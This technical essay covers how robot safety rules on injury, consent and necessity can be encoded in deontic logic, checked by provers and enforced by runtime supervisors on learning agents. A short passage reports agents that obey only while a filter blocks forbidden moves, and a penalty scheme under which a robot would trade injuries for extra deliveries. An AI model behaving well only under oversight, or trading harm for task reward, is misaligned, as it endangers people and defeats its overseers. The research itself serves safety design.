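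The organ plan seems wrong because it uses one person's body as a means of saving others, and the third restriction addresses this. Let u stand for "the robot injures one person as a means of helping another". The restriction adds the rule u ⇒ O¬i, ranked above the necessity rule. The organ plan makes u true, so the new rule overrides the necessity rule and O¬i follows. The consent rule must rank above the new rule, or robots would be forbidden to remove a kidney from a willing donor.

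A robot's planner can test for u by simulating the rescue without the person it would injure. The organ plan fails without the patient who supplies the organs, so u is true. Clearing a path to a patient works better without the bystander, so u is false. The test depends on how a plan works as well as how it ends, so a ranking of outcomes that lists only who lives and who dies cannot express it.

The test does not protect the passengers in the overloaded boat. Without them the boat would have been lighter from the start, so throwing them overboard does not use them as a means. German law is apparently stricter. According to MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*, necessity typically does not justify killing innocent people to save others. A designer who agrees can rank a ban on killing innocent people above the necessity rule. A robot in that boat would then refuse to throw anyone overboard, and everyone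 would drown.

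## Encoding the duty to minimise unavoidable injury

The four-sentence rule set drops the word "unavoidable" from the least-injury duty because the word could excuse a careless robot for hitting hard. The designer must still decide whether the ban on injury applies when a robot can no longer avoid causing one. "As little injury as possible" also needs a scale, and one well-known family of axioms gives a wrong answer on a scale with only four grades.

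### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

A patient slips, and a care robot bruises them. The bruise could come about in at least three ways.

- *Nothing could have prevented it.* The patient falls against the robot while it is locked to its charger and unable to move.
- *It is now settled.* The robot is rolling towards the patient and can no longer stop in time.
- *The robot will in fact do it.* The robot is standing beside the patient and could keep its arms still, but its planner has chosen to catch them with a grip that bruises.

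Suppose the rolling robot is moving at one metre per second and can brake at two metres per second squared. It needs 25 centimetres to stop, but the patient lands 20 centimetres in front of it. The robot can't avoid the collision, but full braking cuts its speed at impact to about 0.45 metres per second and removes 80% of its kinetic energy.

In the third case the bruise is avoidable in every ordinary sense, although people do say "I can't come on Friday" when they have decided to do something else. Software can make the same mistake if it calls an injury unavoidable when it occurs in every plan still under consideration. The injury then counts as unavoidable as soon as the planner discards the harmless plans.

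### Two kinds of necessity and two kinds of obligation

José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic distinguishes settled facts from decisions. Gabbay and Schlechta (2018) describe the 2002 version using two sets of worlds. The larger set contains the worlds that are still possible whatever the agents decide, and the smaller set contains those that are possible given what they have decided. A proposition is potentially necessary if it holds throughout the larger set and actually necessary if it holds throughout the smaller one.

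Ideal obligations specify what ought to happen given the larger set, and actual obligations specify what ought to happen given the smaller one. Neither kind can concern something already fixed in its set.

The ban is O(¬i/⊤) and the least-injury duty is O(m/i), where i again means that the robot injures a person and m means that it causes as little injury as it can. The reasoning for the robot whose planner has chosen the bruising grip is as follows.

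1. The robot could still decide to injure nobody, so it has an ideal obligation not to injure.
2. Given its decision, the injury is fixed, so it has no actual obligation not to injure.
3. Given its decision, it can still grip more or less tightly, so it has an actual obligation to minimise the injury.

The other cases come out differently.

| Situation | Ideal duty not to injure | Actual duty not to injure | Actual duty to minimise |
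|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has decided nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The planner has chosen a bruising grip | Yes | No | Yes |
| The robot cannot stop but can brake | No | No | Yes |
| The patient falls against the locked robot | No | No | No |

The last "yes" in the first row fills a gap left by restricted factual detachment, under which a robot that can still avoid an injury never acquires the duty to be gentle. A further axiom in Carmo and Jones, for conditions that are still open, yields an actual obligation that *if* the robot injures someone, it does so minimally. A robot that injures nobody also satisfies m, so this is the obligation to make m true.

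The second row is doubtful because a decision by the planner has downgraded the ban, as with the robot that had committed to a path through a bystander. Prakken and Sergot see no use for the distinction in cases like the gentle murder. They ask why only one duty should count as actual when both apply as long as the killing is avoidable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether ideal or actual obligations are supposed to guide action. In its example of a broken promise, the ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, while the actual one is to apologise. Nobody can do both, so the two obligations cannot both guide action. The injury rule avoids this objection if the designer writes it with m, because a robot that injures nobody fulfils both obligations. A planner can take both as goals, as long as its decision stays open to revision. If the designer uses g ("the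 robot injures a person, but as little as it can") instead of m, the two obligations conflict and the objection applies.

### When the robot made the injury unavoidable

The "no" entries in the third row follow from the principle that ought implies can. A robot that cannot stop has no obligation to stop, just as O¬i became false in the ranking of outcomes once a collision was inevitable.

Carmo and Jones also apply the principle in the other direction, so that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot avoid doing. Gabbay and Schlechta ask whether someone who is unable to kill their grandmother is then no longer obliged not to kill her, and whether there are "no laws for jail inmates". Their own system retains such obligations, though they admit they chose this partly for simplicity. This is the better choice for an inspector, because under Carmo and Jones's axioms a robot with its arms disconnected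 would have no duty not to hit people, and a query about its rules would not return the ban.

If a ban lapses once a breach is inevitable, a robot could escape it by driving too fast to stop. The remedy, as with dated obligations, is to judge the breach from an earlier moment. Gabbay and Schlechta suggest that an agent violates an obligation if the obligation was in force at some earlier point when the agent could have met it, and the agent has not met it now. When the rolling robot was a metre away, the ban applied and the robot could have stopped, so the collision is a violation, although the robot's present duty is still to brake.

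This definition is too broad. Almost any injury was avoidable at some point, since the robot could have stayed in storage, and even the robot on its charger might have chosen a different charger. A careless robot differs from an unlucky one in having failed to take reasonable precautions, which the logic of necessity does not represent.

A designer can add a separate rule, such as "never move faster than you can stop for a person who may step into your path". A robot that breaks this rule has done wrong even if nobody is hurt. An explicit exception to the ban on injuring people can excuse a robot that follows the rule but still hits someone. Without that exception, the collision breaches the ban, which may suit a hospital that wants to investigate every collision.

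### How a moderate injury became obligatory

Carmo and Jones have revised their axioms several times since 1997, most recently in 2022. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen (2026) found that the latest version still has an unwelcome consequence. In the original example, given that a student does not get an A in an exam, they ought to get a C, even though a B is possible. The argument needs only four outcomes ranked by preference, so it applies equally to no injury, minor injury, moderate injury and severe injury.

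It uses three axioms about what is obligatory in a context, where a context is a set of outcomes taken as given.

- 5(b): Only the part of an obligation that lies inside the context matters. If two sentences agree within the context, one is obligatory there exactly when the other is.
- 5(e): An obligation survives in any narrower context in which it can still be met.
- 5(f): Whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the two combined.

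The two premises are hard to dispute. If the choice is between no injury and a minor one, there ought to be no injury, and if the choice is between a moderate injury and a severe one, the injury ought to be moderate.

| Step | Context | What ought to be the case | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or minor | None | Premise |
| 2 | Moderate or severe | Moderate | Premise |
| 3 | None or minor | None or moderate | Step 1, 5(b) |
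| 4 | Moderate or severe | None or moderate | Step 2, 5(b) |
| 5 | Any of the four | None or moderate | Steps 3 and 4, 5(f) |
| 6 | Minor, moderate or severe | None or moderate | Step 5, 5(e) |
| 7 | Minor, moderate or severe | Moderate | Step 6, 5(b) |

Step 7 means that if the robot injures someone at all, it ought to injure them moderately. Adding the least-injury duty as a premise does not remove this conclusion. If the robot injures someone, it would then have two obligations, one to make the injury minor and one to make it moderate.

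Earlier versions have worse problems. In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2020) showed that breaking one duty can make an unrelated act obligatory. This happens because of axiom 5(d), which turns an obligation in a narrow context into a wider-context obligation that either the narrow context does not hold or the original obligation is met. On the injury scale, the ban alone is enough to cause problems.

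1. There ought to be no injury (the ban).
2. If the outcome is anything short of a severe injury, there ought to be no injury (5(e)).
3. There ought to be either no injury or a severe one (5(d)).
4. If there is some injury, there ought to be either none or a severe one (5(e)).
5. If there is some injury, it ought to be severe (5(b)).

The same steps work for a minor or a moderate injury, so every grade of injury becomes obligatory once the robot has injured someone. The strongest version of the 1997 system also allows combining any two obligations. Combining "minor" with "severe" gives an obligation that nobody can meet, and another axiom rules out such obligations, so the ban contradicts the axioms.

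Kjos-Hanssen's classification theorem shows that the system has only three kinds of model when there are finitely many possible worlds. In the first there are no obligations, and in the second the only obligations are trivial ones that nobody could break. In the third, exactly one world is forbidden, and the only real obligation is to avoid it. A ban on injury must forbid at least two worlds, one with a light bump and one with a hard blow, so none of these models can represent it.

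Kjos-Hanssen checked all these results in the proof assistant Lean, so anyone who rejects step 7 has to give up an axiom or a premise. Axiom 5(e) is the obvious candidate, but it is meant to keep other duties in force after one has been violated. In Prakken and Sergot's example, someone ought to go to a neighbour's birthday party and later ought to pay their taxes. Missing the party does not cancel the duty to pay them. Likewise, a robot that has hit one patient must still not hit the next.

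The earlier paper attributes the problem to mixing two ideas of obligation, both based on the ideal worlds in a context. Under the first, a sentence is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds, while under the second it must be true in all the ideal worlds and no others. The derivation for the injury scale fails under either idea alone, but at a different step for each.

- On the first idea, "none or moderate" is obligatory at step 5, because the ideal outcome is no injury. Once some injury is given, the ideal outcome is a minor one, so step 6 fails.
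- On the second, "none or moderate" is too broad to be obligatory when all four outcomes are open, so step 5 fails.

Rankings of outcomes rest on the first idea, which suits the injury rule better because it lets a robot infer weaker obligations from stronger ones. If the designer computes the ranking from the rules each outcome violates, as Delgrande and Parent do, the next patient also stays protected after the robot injures one, because hitting both violates more rules than hitting one.

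Carmo and Jones had conjectured that such rankings are unnecessary and that settledness is the key to duties that follow a breach. The injury scale suggests that a robot needs both, because settledness determines when a fallback duty takes effect but doesn't place a minor injury above a moderate one in every context that contains both. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) presents a theorem prover for Carmo and Jones's logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so a designer who wants their two kinds of obligation can test the scale on it first.

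### How consent switches off the duty to minimise

In defeasible deontic logic, the compensation operator ⊗ makes the duty to minimise injury depend on a breach of the ban on injury, which gives the wrong result in surgery. Suppose an operation needs a four-centimetre incision and the robot makes a twelve-centimetre one. The facts are i (injury), s (consent) and ¬m (more injury than necessary).

- Chain: ⇒ O(¬i ⊗ m)
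- Consent rule: s ⇒ Pi, ranked above the chain

*Must the robot minimise the injury?*

1. The consent rule defeats the chain at its first link, so the program refutes O¬i, as it did when the ban was a separate rule.
2. Without O¬i there is no breach to activate the second link, so the program discards the chain as a reason for m.
3. No other rule supports m, so the program refutes Om.

The patient has a wound three times as long as necessary, and the log shows no violation.

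The operator works as its designers intended. In the Australian credit statute, as Governatori and colleagues encode it, a licence is an exception to the ban. A licensed lender should not owe the civil penalty, so the exception rightly removes the whole chain. Unlike a penalty, which makes sense only after wrongdoing, a limit on harm makes sense whenever there is harm.

Splitting the chain into two rules does not help if the second rule still depends on a breach, as O¬i, i ⇒ Om does. Consent removes O¬i, the rule's first condition, so Om can no longer be derived, just as with the chain.

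The original least-injury rule, i ⇒ Om, depends only on the injury, so it still applies when the person has consented, but it takes effect only once i is among the facts. Since a robot that injures nobody satisfies m anyway, the designer can drop the condition and write ⇒ Om. The robot then has the duty at all times, even when its sensors have missed the first contact. The same change would be dangerous with g in place of m, because the robot would always have a duty to injure people gently.

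### Least injury compared with what?

The letter m has to mean the least injury among the ways of completing the operation. If it meant the least injury among all the robot's options, every useful incision would violate it, because the surgical robot could always injure the patient less by making a small scratch and stopping, or by not operating at all.

That wording is risky in other cases because it would again allow the delivery robot to bump into people to keep to its schedule. A purpose should therefore limit the comparison only if consent or necessity justifies injury for that purpose. Surgery and catching a falling patient qualify, but deliveries do not.

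The designer also has to specify what the robot should minimise. The severity of injury, the number of people injured and the probability of injury are all reasonable choices, but they can lead to different actions. Suppose the care robot has three ways to save the falling patient from a broken hip.

| Action | Chance of injury | Injury if it happens | Expected number of people injured |
|---|---|---|---|
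| Grip the patient's arm | 100% | A bruise (minor) | 1 |
| Catch the patient round the chest | 8% | A cracked rib (moderate) | 0.08 |
| Block the fall with its body | 4% | A cracked rib each for the patient and two bystanders (moderate) | 0.12 |

A robot grips the patient's arm if it minimises the worst possible injury, catches the patient round the chest if it minimises the expected number of people injured, and blocks the fall if it minimises the chance of injuring anyone.

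A possible compromise is to score each injury and minimise the expected total, but the disagreement then becomes one about the scores. If a bruise counts as 1 and a cracked rib as 10, the totals are 1 for the arm, 0.8 for the chest and 1.2 for the block, so the robot should catch the patient round the chest. If a cracked rib counts as 20, the totals are 1, 1.6 and 2.4, and it should grip the arm. The answer changes when a cracked rib counts as 12.5 bruises, and few hospitals will have a view on whether the right score is above or below that.

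Minimising the worst outcome avoids the need for such a number, but it would make the robot bruise a patient for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a cracked rib. A designer can have the robot ignore risks below some threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, but a hospital can at least discuss it in terms it understands.

### Where the grades could come from

Industrial safety standards supply part of a scale. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 adopted its approach. Under the 2016 limits, a robot may press on a hand with up to 140 newtons but on a face with only 65. A scale based on force alone would therefore rate a 100-newton push the same in both places, even though it exceeds only the limit for the face.

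These limits mark roughly where contact starts to hurt, so they help to separate "no injury" from the rest. They are little help in predicting how bad an injury above the limit will be. For the upper arm, the limit is 150 newtons for lasting contact and 300 for a brief impact. Holding up a 70-kilogram patient takes nearly 700 newtons. If the robot has to hold the patient's whole weight by one arm, every successful catch exceeds the limit, and the standard provides no basis for preferring a better catch to a worse one.

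For the higher grades, a designer could adopt the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trauma doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). The robot would then need a model that predicts the grade from the force, the body part and the person. Industrial limits assume working adults, but an 85-year-old on blood thinners will bruise much more easily.

### Planning when every plan breaks a rule

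Roboticists have also worked on this problem. In 2013 Jana Tumova, Emilio Frazzoli and others developed minimum-violation planning for robots that cannot reach their goal without breaking a safety rule. The planner looks for a route that reaches the goal while breaking the least important rules for the shortest time.

This approach is sensible for getting a car past a vehicle that is blocking its lane. It is unsuitable for the injury rule because the planner must reach its goal even if that means breaking safety rules. To let the robot give up a goal such as delivering linen, the designer has to make that goal another rule, ranked below the ban on injury.

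Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019 for self-driving cars, make this duty easy to encode. Each rule scores every plan by how badly the plan breaks it, with zero for a plan that keeps it. The designer ranks the rules, leaving some unranked against each other if necessary. One plan is at least as good as another if, wherever it scores worse on a rule, it scores better on a more important one.

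A ban on injury that scores each plan by the severity of the harm it would cause needs no separate fallback duty to minimise unavoidable injury. If every remaining plan injures someone, the planner picks the one with the lowest score. That score is still above zero, which marks the plan as a breach of the ban.

Consent causes the same difficulty as it did for the chain, though. To stop surgery from counting as a breach, the designer has to leave agreed incisions out of the score, and then nothing keeps them small. The remedy is again a second rule, this time about all injuries, whether permitted or not. Its place in the ranking settles what the robot compares an injury with:

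1. Cause no injury that lacks an exception.
2. Carry out the agreed operation or the justified rescue.
3. Keep all injuries, including permitted ones, as small as possible.
4. Complete other tasks, such as deliveries.

Under this ranking, the surgical robot makes the four-centimetre incision, because a longer one scores worse on the third rule and no better on the second. If scar tissue makes a twelve-centimetre incision necessary, the robot makes one of that length. If the second and third rules were swapped, it would never operate. The delivery robot waits for people to move, because its task ranks below both rules about injury.

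The second rule should assess only whether the operation or rescue succeeds. If it scored how well the operation went, the robot would accept any amount of extra cutting within the patient's consent for the slightest improvement in the result, because no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one.

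## Checking the encoding by machine and running it on a robot

Software can find many of the faults described so far before a robot uses the rules. Theorem provers show what follows from an encoding, and model finders show what does not. Neither can check whether the robot's camera data is accurate, so the rules also need trials on a robot or in a simulation.

### Provers and model finders

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method that lets a designer test one rule set in several deontic logics. LogiKEy defines each logic inside classical higher-order logic, which can describe possible worlds and rankings directly. A version of the classical ranking logic takes about 30 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle includes Sledgehammer, which passes a question to several automatic provers,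 and Nitpick, which searches for models and countermodels. These tools can catch mistakes that experts miss. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) mentions a paradox that had returned to a philosopher's theory of abstract objects and went unnoticed until someone encoded the theory in Isabelle.

The 2019 paper tests data protection rules with the same structure as the rules about calling the surgeon. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it does, it must keep the data, and if it does not, it must erase them. In the example, the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In SDL, Nitpick found no model, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. Provers also derived a duty to erase the data, a duty to keep them and a duty to kill Mary, the other person in the example. In the ranking logic, Nitpick found a model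 of the same rules and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary.

Each of the six tests for an encoding becomes a question of this kind.

| Test | Question | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the rules have a model together with the facts of each case? | Yes |
| 2 | After the careless blow, is injury still forbidden? | Yes |
| 3 | After the agreed incision, does a violation follow? | No |
| 4 | Is consent forbidden? | No |
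| 5 | After the agreed incision, must the robot still minimise injury? | Yes |
| 6 | Does consent to removing an appendix permit removing a kidney? | No |

A proof settles tests 2 and 5, a model settles test 1, and countermodels settle the rest. If the tools time out, the test remains undecided. Nitpick searches only finite models, so it cannot find a model for rules under which every injury has a milder alternative.

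The ban O¬i and the duty to operate given consent, O(i/s), pass the first test because they have a model. A designer who stops there will miss the prohibited exception, which the fourth question is needed to find.

LogiKEy also lets the designer see which assumption causes a fault. Suppose consent only permits the operation, written P(i/s). In the Isabelle encoding, a best world must be at least as good as every alternative.

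1. Suppose some best world, v, contains consent. By the ban, it contains no injury.
2. By P(i/s), some world w is best among those with consent and contains an injury. So w is at least as good as v.
3. Since v is at least as good as every world, so is w, provided that "at least as good as" is transitive.
4. Then w is a best world with an injury, which contradicts the ban.

Consent is therefore forbidden if the ranking is transitive. Without transitivity there is a countermodel with three worlds, but its ranking is hard to defend. In that ranking, operating with consent is at least as good as leaving a consenting patient alone, which is at least as good as having no consent and no injury. But operating with consent is not at least as good as having no consent and no injury.

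The same fault occurs in a system designed for easy implementation. In *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (2026), Casini, Meyer and colleagues answer questions about obligations and permissions by calling ordinary description logic reasoners, which many developers already use to classify things. Given the ban and a permission to injure those who consent, their basic procedure implies that the ideal cases contain no consent. Similarly, in their own example, PhD students need not pay tax, which the paper encodes as a duty not to pay, but those who work must pay. It follows that PhD students ought not to work. The paper then combines norms with expectations, which is also how Parent avoids prohibited exceptions.

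No list of questions will reveal every fault. Kjos-Hanssen found the result that makes a moderate injury obligatory by studying the output of a computer algebra script, not by asking about it. With only four grades of injury, there are 15 possible contexts and 16 sentences that could be obligatory in each, so a program can list every obligation for a person to read.

It also helps to check what the rules allow. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an Intel proposal for how self-driving cars should behave, and derived that it lets a car facilitate an accident. The equivalent question for the injury rule is whether a robot may stand by while a patient falls. It may if necessity permits the catch but does not require it.

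Language models can now draft the formulas, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* mentions students using the models for a first attempt. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) embeds several deontic logics in higher-order logic so that provers can check a language model's reasoning. But a prover doesn't check whether the formulas match the English, so if a model translates "consent permits the incision" as an obligation, every proof will still be valid.

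### Breaches as costs

Answer set programming has weak constraints, which a solution may break for a stated penalty. The solver returns the solutions with the lowest total penalty. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* gives a general method for encoding norms as weak constraints, with separate patterns for exceptions and for duties that follow a breach. The method gives these results for the injury rule, with a penalty of 1 for each rule.

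| Case | Cost from the ban | Cost from the least-injury duty |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 0 | 0 |
| Light careless blow | 1 | 0 |
| Hard careless blow | 1 | 1 |
| Agreed incision, as small as possible | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed incision, longer than necessary | 0 | 1 |

The costs are right in all five cases, but the conclusions are not. The recipe rejects any solution in which an agent does something forbidden, so once the facts include an injury, no solution contains the ban. An inspector who reads the solution will think the blow was allowed. The breach shows only in the cost, so the robot's log must record the cost as well as the solution.

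The cottage regulations don't make clear whether a fence by the sea may be black. The paper's encoding allows it by making the location an exception to both the ban on fences and the colour rule. If a designer treated consent the same way, the penalty in the last row would fall to 0, so the exception for consent should appear only in the constraint for the ban on injury.

### A cube in a forbidden cell

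Waldner and colleagues tested a ban, an exception and a contrary-to-duty rule on a simulated robot. The robot, an arm with a paddle, pushed a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 centimetres wide. In every run, the cube started in one of the eight outer cells and had to reach the opposite one, so the shortest route often led through the centre cell, which was forbidden. The arm had to work out the cube's position from camera images.

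The exception depended on a coloured sign. When the sign was yellow, the robot had to take the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube had stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turned green and the cube was allowed in the centre. Otherwise the sign turned red and the robot had to stop. If the cube was in the centre without permission, a contrary-to-duty rule required the robot to move it out.

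Three agents differed in how they used the verdicts derived from the rules in defeasible deontic logic. Each agent made 400 runs. The last column gives the scores for only the ban on the centre.

| Agent | Treatment of a predicted violation | Reached the goal | Obeyed the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Realistic" | Ignores it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| "Deviant" | Counts it as 6.7 centimetres of lost progress | 95.8% | 44.8% |
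| "Social" | Discards the action | 66.2% | 65.5% |

When judged on all the rules, the social agent complied in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It reached the goal less often because a violation turned the sign red and stopped the agent.

The ban in this test concerned the position of a cube, which is much easier to define and measure than injury to people. A compliance rate of 65% would be far too low for a ban on injuring people, but most failures came from the camera and the predictions rather than the logic. When the researchers gave the planner the cube's true position, it complied in 93% of runs.

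On average, the predicted position was 3.1 centimetres from the true one, and for one action in a hundred the error was at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell. The researchers then had the planner treat the cube as extending 4 centimetres further in each direction. Compliance rose to 88.7%, and the robot reached its goal more often. A margin like this would help a delivery robot avoid bystanders, but not a surgical robot, which has to touch the patient and must locate the end of the agreed incision to within millimetres.

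Perception errors also triggered duties that did not apply. For the social agent, the contrary-to-duty rule produced 129 orders to leave the centre, and in 68 of them the cube was not in the centre. A false order to move a cube wastes a few seconds, but a robot that wrongly concluded it had hurt someone might abandon a patient it was supporting and go to call a surgeon. The unconditional least-injury duty, ⇒ Om, avoids this problem because a false report of an injury does not affect it.

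The exception worked much better than one might conclude from these figures. When the cube was outside the centre, the social agent moved it in on 7.4% of its decisions while the ban applied and on 53.5% under a green sign. The agent therefore used the permission without treating it as an order, which is what a consent rule needs.

One rule forbids the robot to move when two other rules conflict and neither has a stated priority. The first of these obliges the robot to put the cube in the centre when it sees a red sign, and the second is the ban, which forbids putting it there. Staying still, like calling a human, is suitable during a scheduled operation but not during a cardiac arrest.

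### Changing the rules during a run

In a second experiment, partway through each run, the researchers added a rule ordering the robot to return the cube to its starting cell. They also turned the sign back to white, which cancelled any permission. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there while the sign was green. The robot moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs, and it returned the cube to the starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

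This resembles a patient withdrawing consent during an operation, but it is much easier to handle because a cube can leave the centre at once without harm.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), by Taylor Olson, Roberto Salas-Damian and Kenneth Forbus, also addresses this problem. According to Waldner and colleagues, the norms in the paper's system change at runtime too, but the system works only with symbols and has no perception. Its results therefore cannot be used to measure how often a robot would apply a new rule to the wrong facts.

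### One rule, several measurements

"Keep the cube out of the centre" can apply to the cube's midpoint or to any part of it, and to its whole path or only to the moments when it is at rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under each reading. For the social agent, compliance ranged from 65.5%, when no part of the cube could enter at any time, to 97.8%, when only the midpoint at rest counted. This difference of 32.3 percentage points is larger than the one perfect perception made.

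"Injury" leaves even more room for interpretation. A designer might count any contact that hurts, any contact that leaves a mark, or any force above an industrial limit. A monitor that checks only the arm's resting positions would miss a blow to a bystander mid-swing. Whoever approves the rule should therefore also approve how injury is measured.

The planner took 12.5 seconds for each action, while the logic took 16.6 milliseconds per verdict. The planner's delay is acceptable for pushing a cube, but a falling patient would have been on the floor for more than 11 seconds before the robot moved. A robot that catches people therefore needs a much faster planner or a set of prepared responses.

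### A supervisor for learning agents

Many robots will learn their behaviour by trial and error instead of planning it. In 2021 Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori published a normative supervisor for such agents, a separate module that checks the possible actions against norms written in defeasible deontic logic and lets the trained agent choose among those that comply. If no action complies, the agent takes the least bad one.

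They tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player scores points by eating pellets and, at certain times, ghosts. A "vegan" version forbids eating ghosts, and a "vegetarian" version allows the orange ghost but not the blue one. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* later compared this supervisor with one based on weak constraints. The researchers trained an agent on 250 games and evaluated it on 1,000.

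| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Defeasible logic | 90.7% | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegan | Weak constraints | 91.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Vegetarian | Defeasible logic | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.790 |
| Vegetarian | Weak constraints | 90.6% | 0.001 | 0.788 |

Both supervisors kept the exception separate from the ban. The agent freely ate the orange ghost when the norms allowed it and almost never ate the blue one. In the vegetarian game, the version with weak constraints won less often. Its designers think this is probably because it put avoiding forbidden ghosts ahead of winning. A robot near people should likewise put obeying its prohibitions ahead of completing its task.

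One of the two main causes of the remaining violations was that ghosts sometimes trapped Pac-Man from both sides, so every move risked eating one. A robot under the injury rule should choose the lightest injury when every action risks injuring someone. A supervisor that only counts broken rules could not distinguish two hard blows of different severity, so it would need graded scores like those in rulebooks.

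The other cause was that the situation could change during a move. Pac-Man and a ghost could reach a special pellet at the same time, and eating the pellet made the ghost edible just before they collided. A robot that judges a movement by the situation at its start could likewise miss that the movement will startle a patient into the robot's path.

A third set of norms allowed Pac-Man to eat orange ghosts once it had eaten any ghost, and required it to stop for one move after each. It ate an average of 0.043 orange ghosts per game, compared with 0.018 under the vegan norms. The equivalent rule for a robot would be dreadful, because once the robot had injured one patient, it would be allowed to injure the next. An exception to the injury rule should never depend on the robot having already broken that rule.

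### Penalties and restraining bolts

A supervisor does not change the agent's preferences, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) show why this is a risk in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They had agents explore 24 random grids in which coins were worth points but the agent was supposed to avoid them with a probability of at least 75%. A filter blocked every forbidden move during training, so the agents never broke the rule, but they did not learn to follow it. Without the filter, their average chance of avoiding the coins would have been below 20%. A robot trained this way might injure people as soon as its supervisor crashed.

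The alternative is to change what the agent learns. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. The learning methods kept a separate score for violations, and the approach worked whatever the size of the punishment.

Restraining bolts, named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*, are a related technique. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority describes acceptable behaviour in a logic of event sequences, using its own sensors and vocabulary. The agent then learns to do its task while conforming to that description as far as possible. Because the formulas describe sequences, they can express rules such as "no incision before consent".

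In 2024 Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted restraining bolts to legal and ethical norms by attaching a penalty to each violation. Even when no action complies, the agent can still choose the one with the highest total score. But that score also includes rewards for its task. If the penalty for an injury is 100 points and the reward for a delivery is 10, a robot will injure someone whenever doing so lets it make more than ten extra deliveries. Their 2025 follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treats each norm as a separate objective, so a designer can rank norms instead of adjusting penalties by trial and error. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives learning agents defeasible norms, including the form that the consent exception takes, an obligation combined with a permission to do the opposite under some condition.

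### Checking a fallback duty by forcing the breach

A well-behaved agent rarely breaks its primary duty, so ordinary testing reveals little about what it does afterwards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas simulated a drone flying across a grid in a wind that pushed it off course 30% of the time. The drone had a duty to reach a checkpoint on its next move with a probability of at least 70%. If the wind took it north towards a playground instead, it had a duty to return to the start on the following move with a probability of at least 60%. To test this second duty, they forced the drone north and checked whether the duty held there.

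The same method can test the least-injury duty. A tester can start a simulation at the point where a robot arm can no longer avoid hitting someone but can still brake, and check that it brakes. In the drone example, however, the drone had chosen the right move, so the "violation" was arguably just bad luck. A test of the injury rule should also include breaches that the robot chose.

A bigger problem is that this logic derives duties from rewards. The agent ought to do something if every policy that maximises its expected reward does it. The drone had a duty to reach the checkpoint only because the researchers had put a high reward there. Under this definition, a robot whose reward favoured hitting people hard would have a duty to do so. The check can therefore show that a reward matches the injury rule, but the rule has to be specified independently of the reward.

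In another experiment, the drone could fly over the playground if it visited the checkpoint, where staff would inspect its cargo. This should have given it a short route, but the policy that used the exception scored less than 40, while the policy of avoiding the playground scored almost 120. The drone's policy depended only on its current position, so the drone could not behave differently after the inspection. A surgical robot will have the same difficulty unless its current state includes whether the patient has consented.

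### Rules in plain language

Some robots receive their safety rules as text. Google DeepMind's AutoRT system (2024) used a language model to propose tasks for robots in office buildings, and gave the model a "robot constitution" that begins with a ban on injuring human beings. A further rule excludes any task involving people, animals or other living things. This rule avoids the problem of exceptions, but it rules out surgery, resuscitation and catching a falling patient.

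In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers released the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise dangerous or undesirable robot behaviour. They also had a language model amend constitutions, which are written sets of rules, to make them more nuanced. With the best generated constitution, a model's answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Rules written in ordinary language can mention "valid consent" without a separate propositional letter for every patient and procedure. But a theorem prover can't check whether an amended text still forbids a careless blow, or which of two clauses takes precedence, so the designer can only test more cases.

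None of the systems described here encodes consent or necessity on a physical robot. The arm, Pac-Man and the drone exist only in simulation, and AutoRT's robots were not allowed to do tasks that involve people. A first physical test could avoid putting anyone at risk by having an arm work on a dummy with force sensors, with a signed form in place of the green sign.
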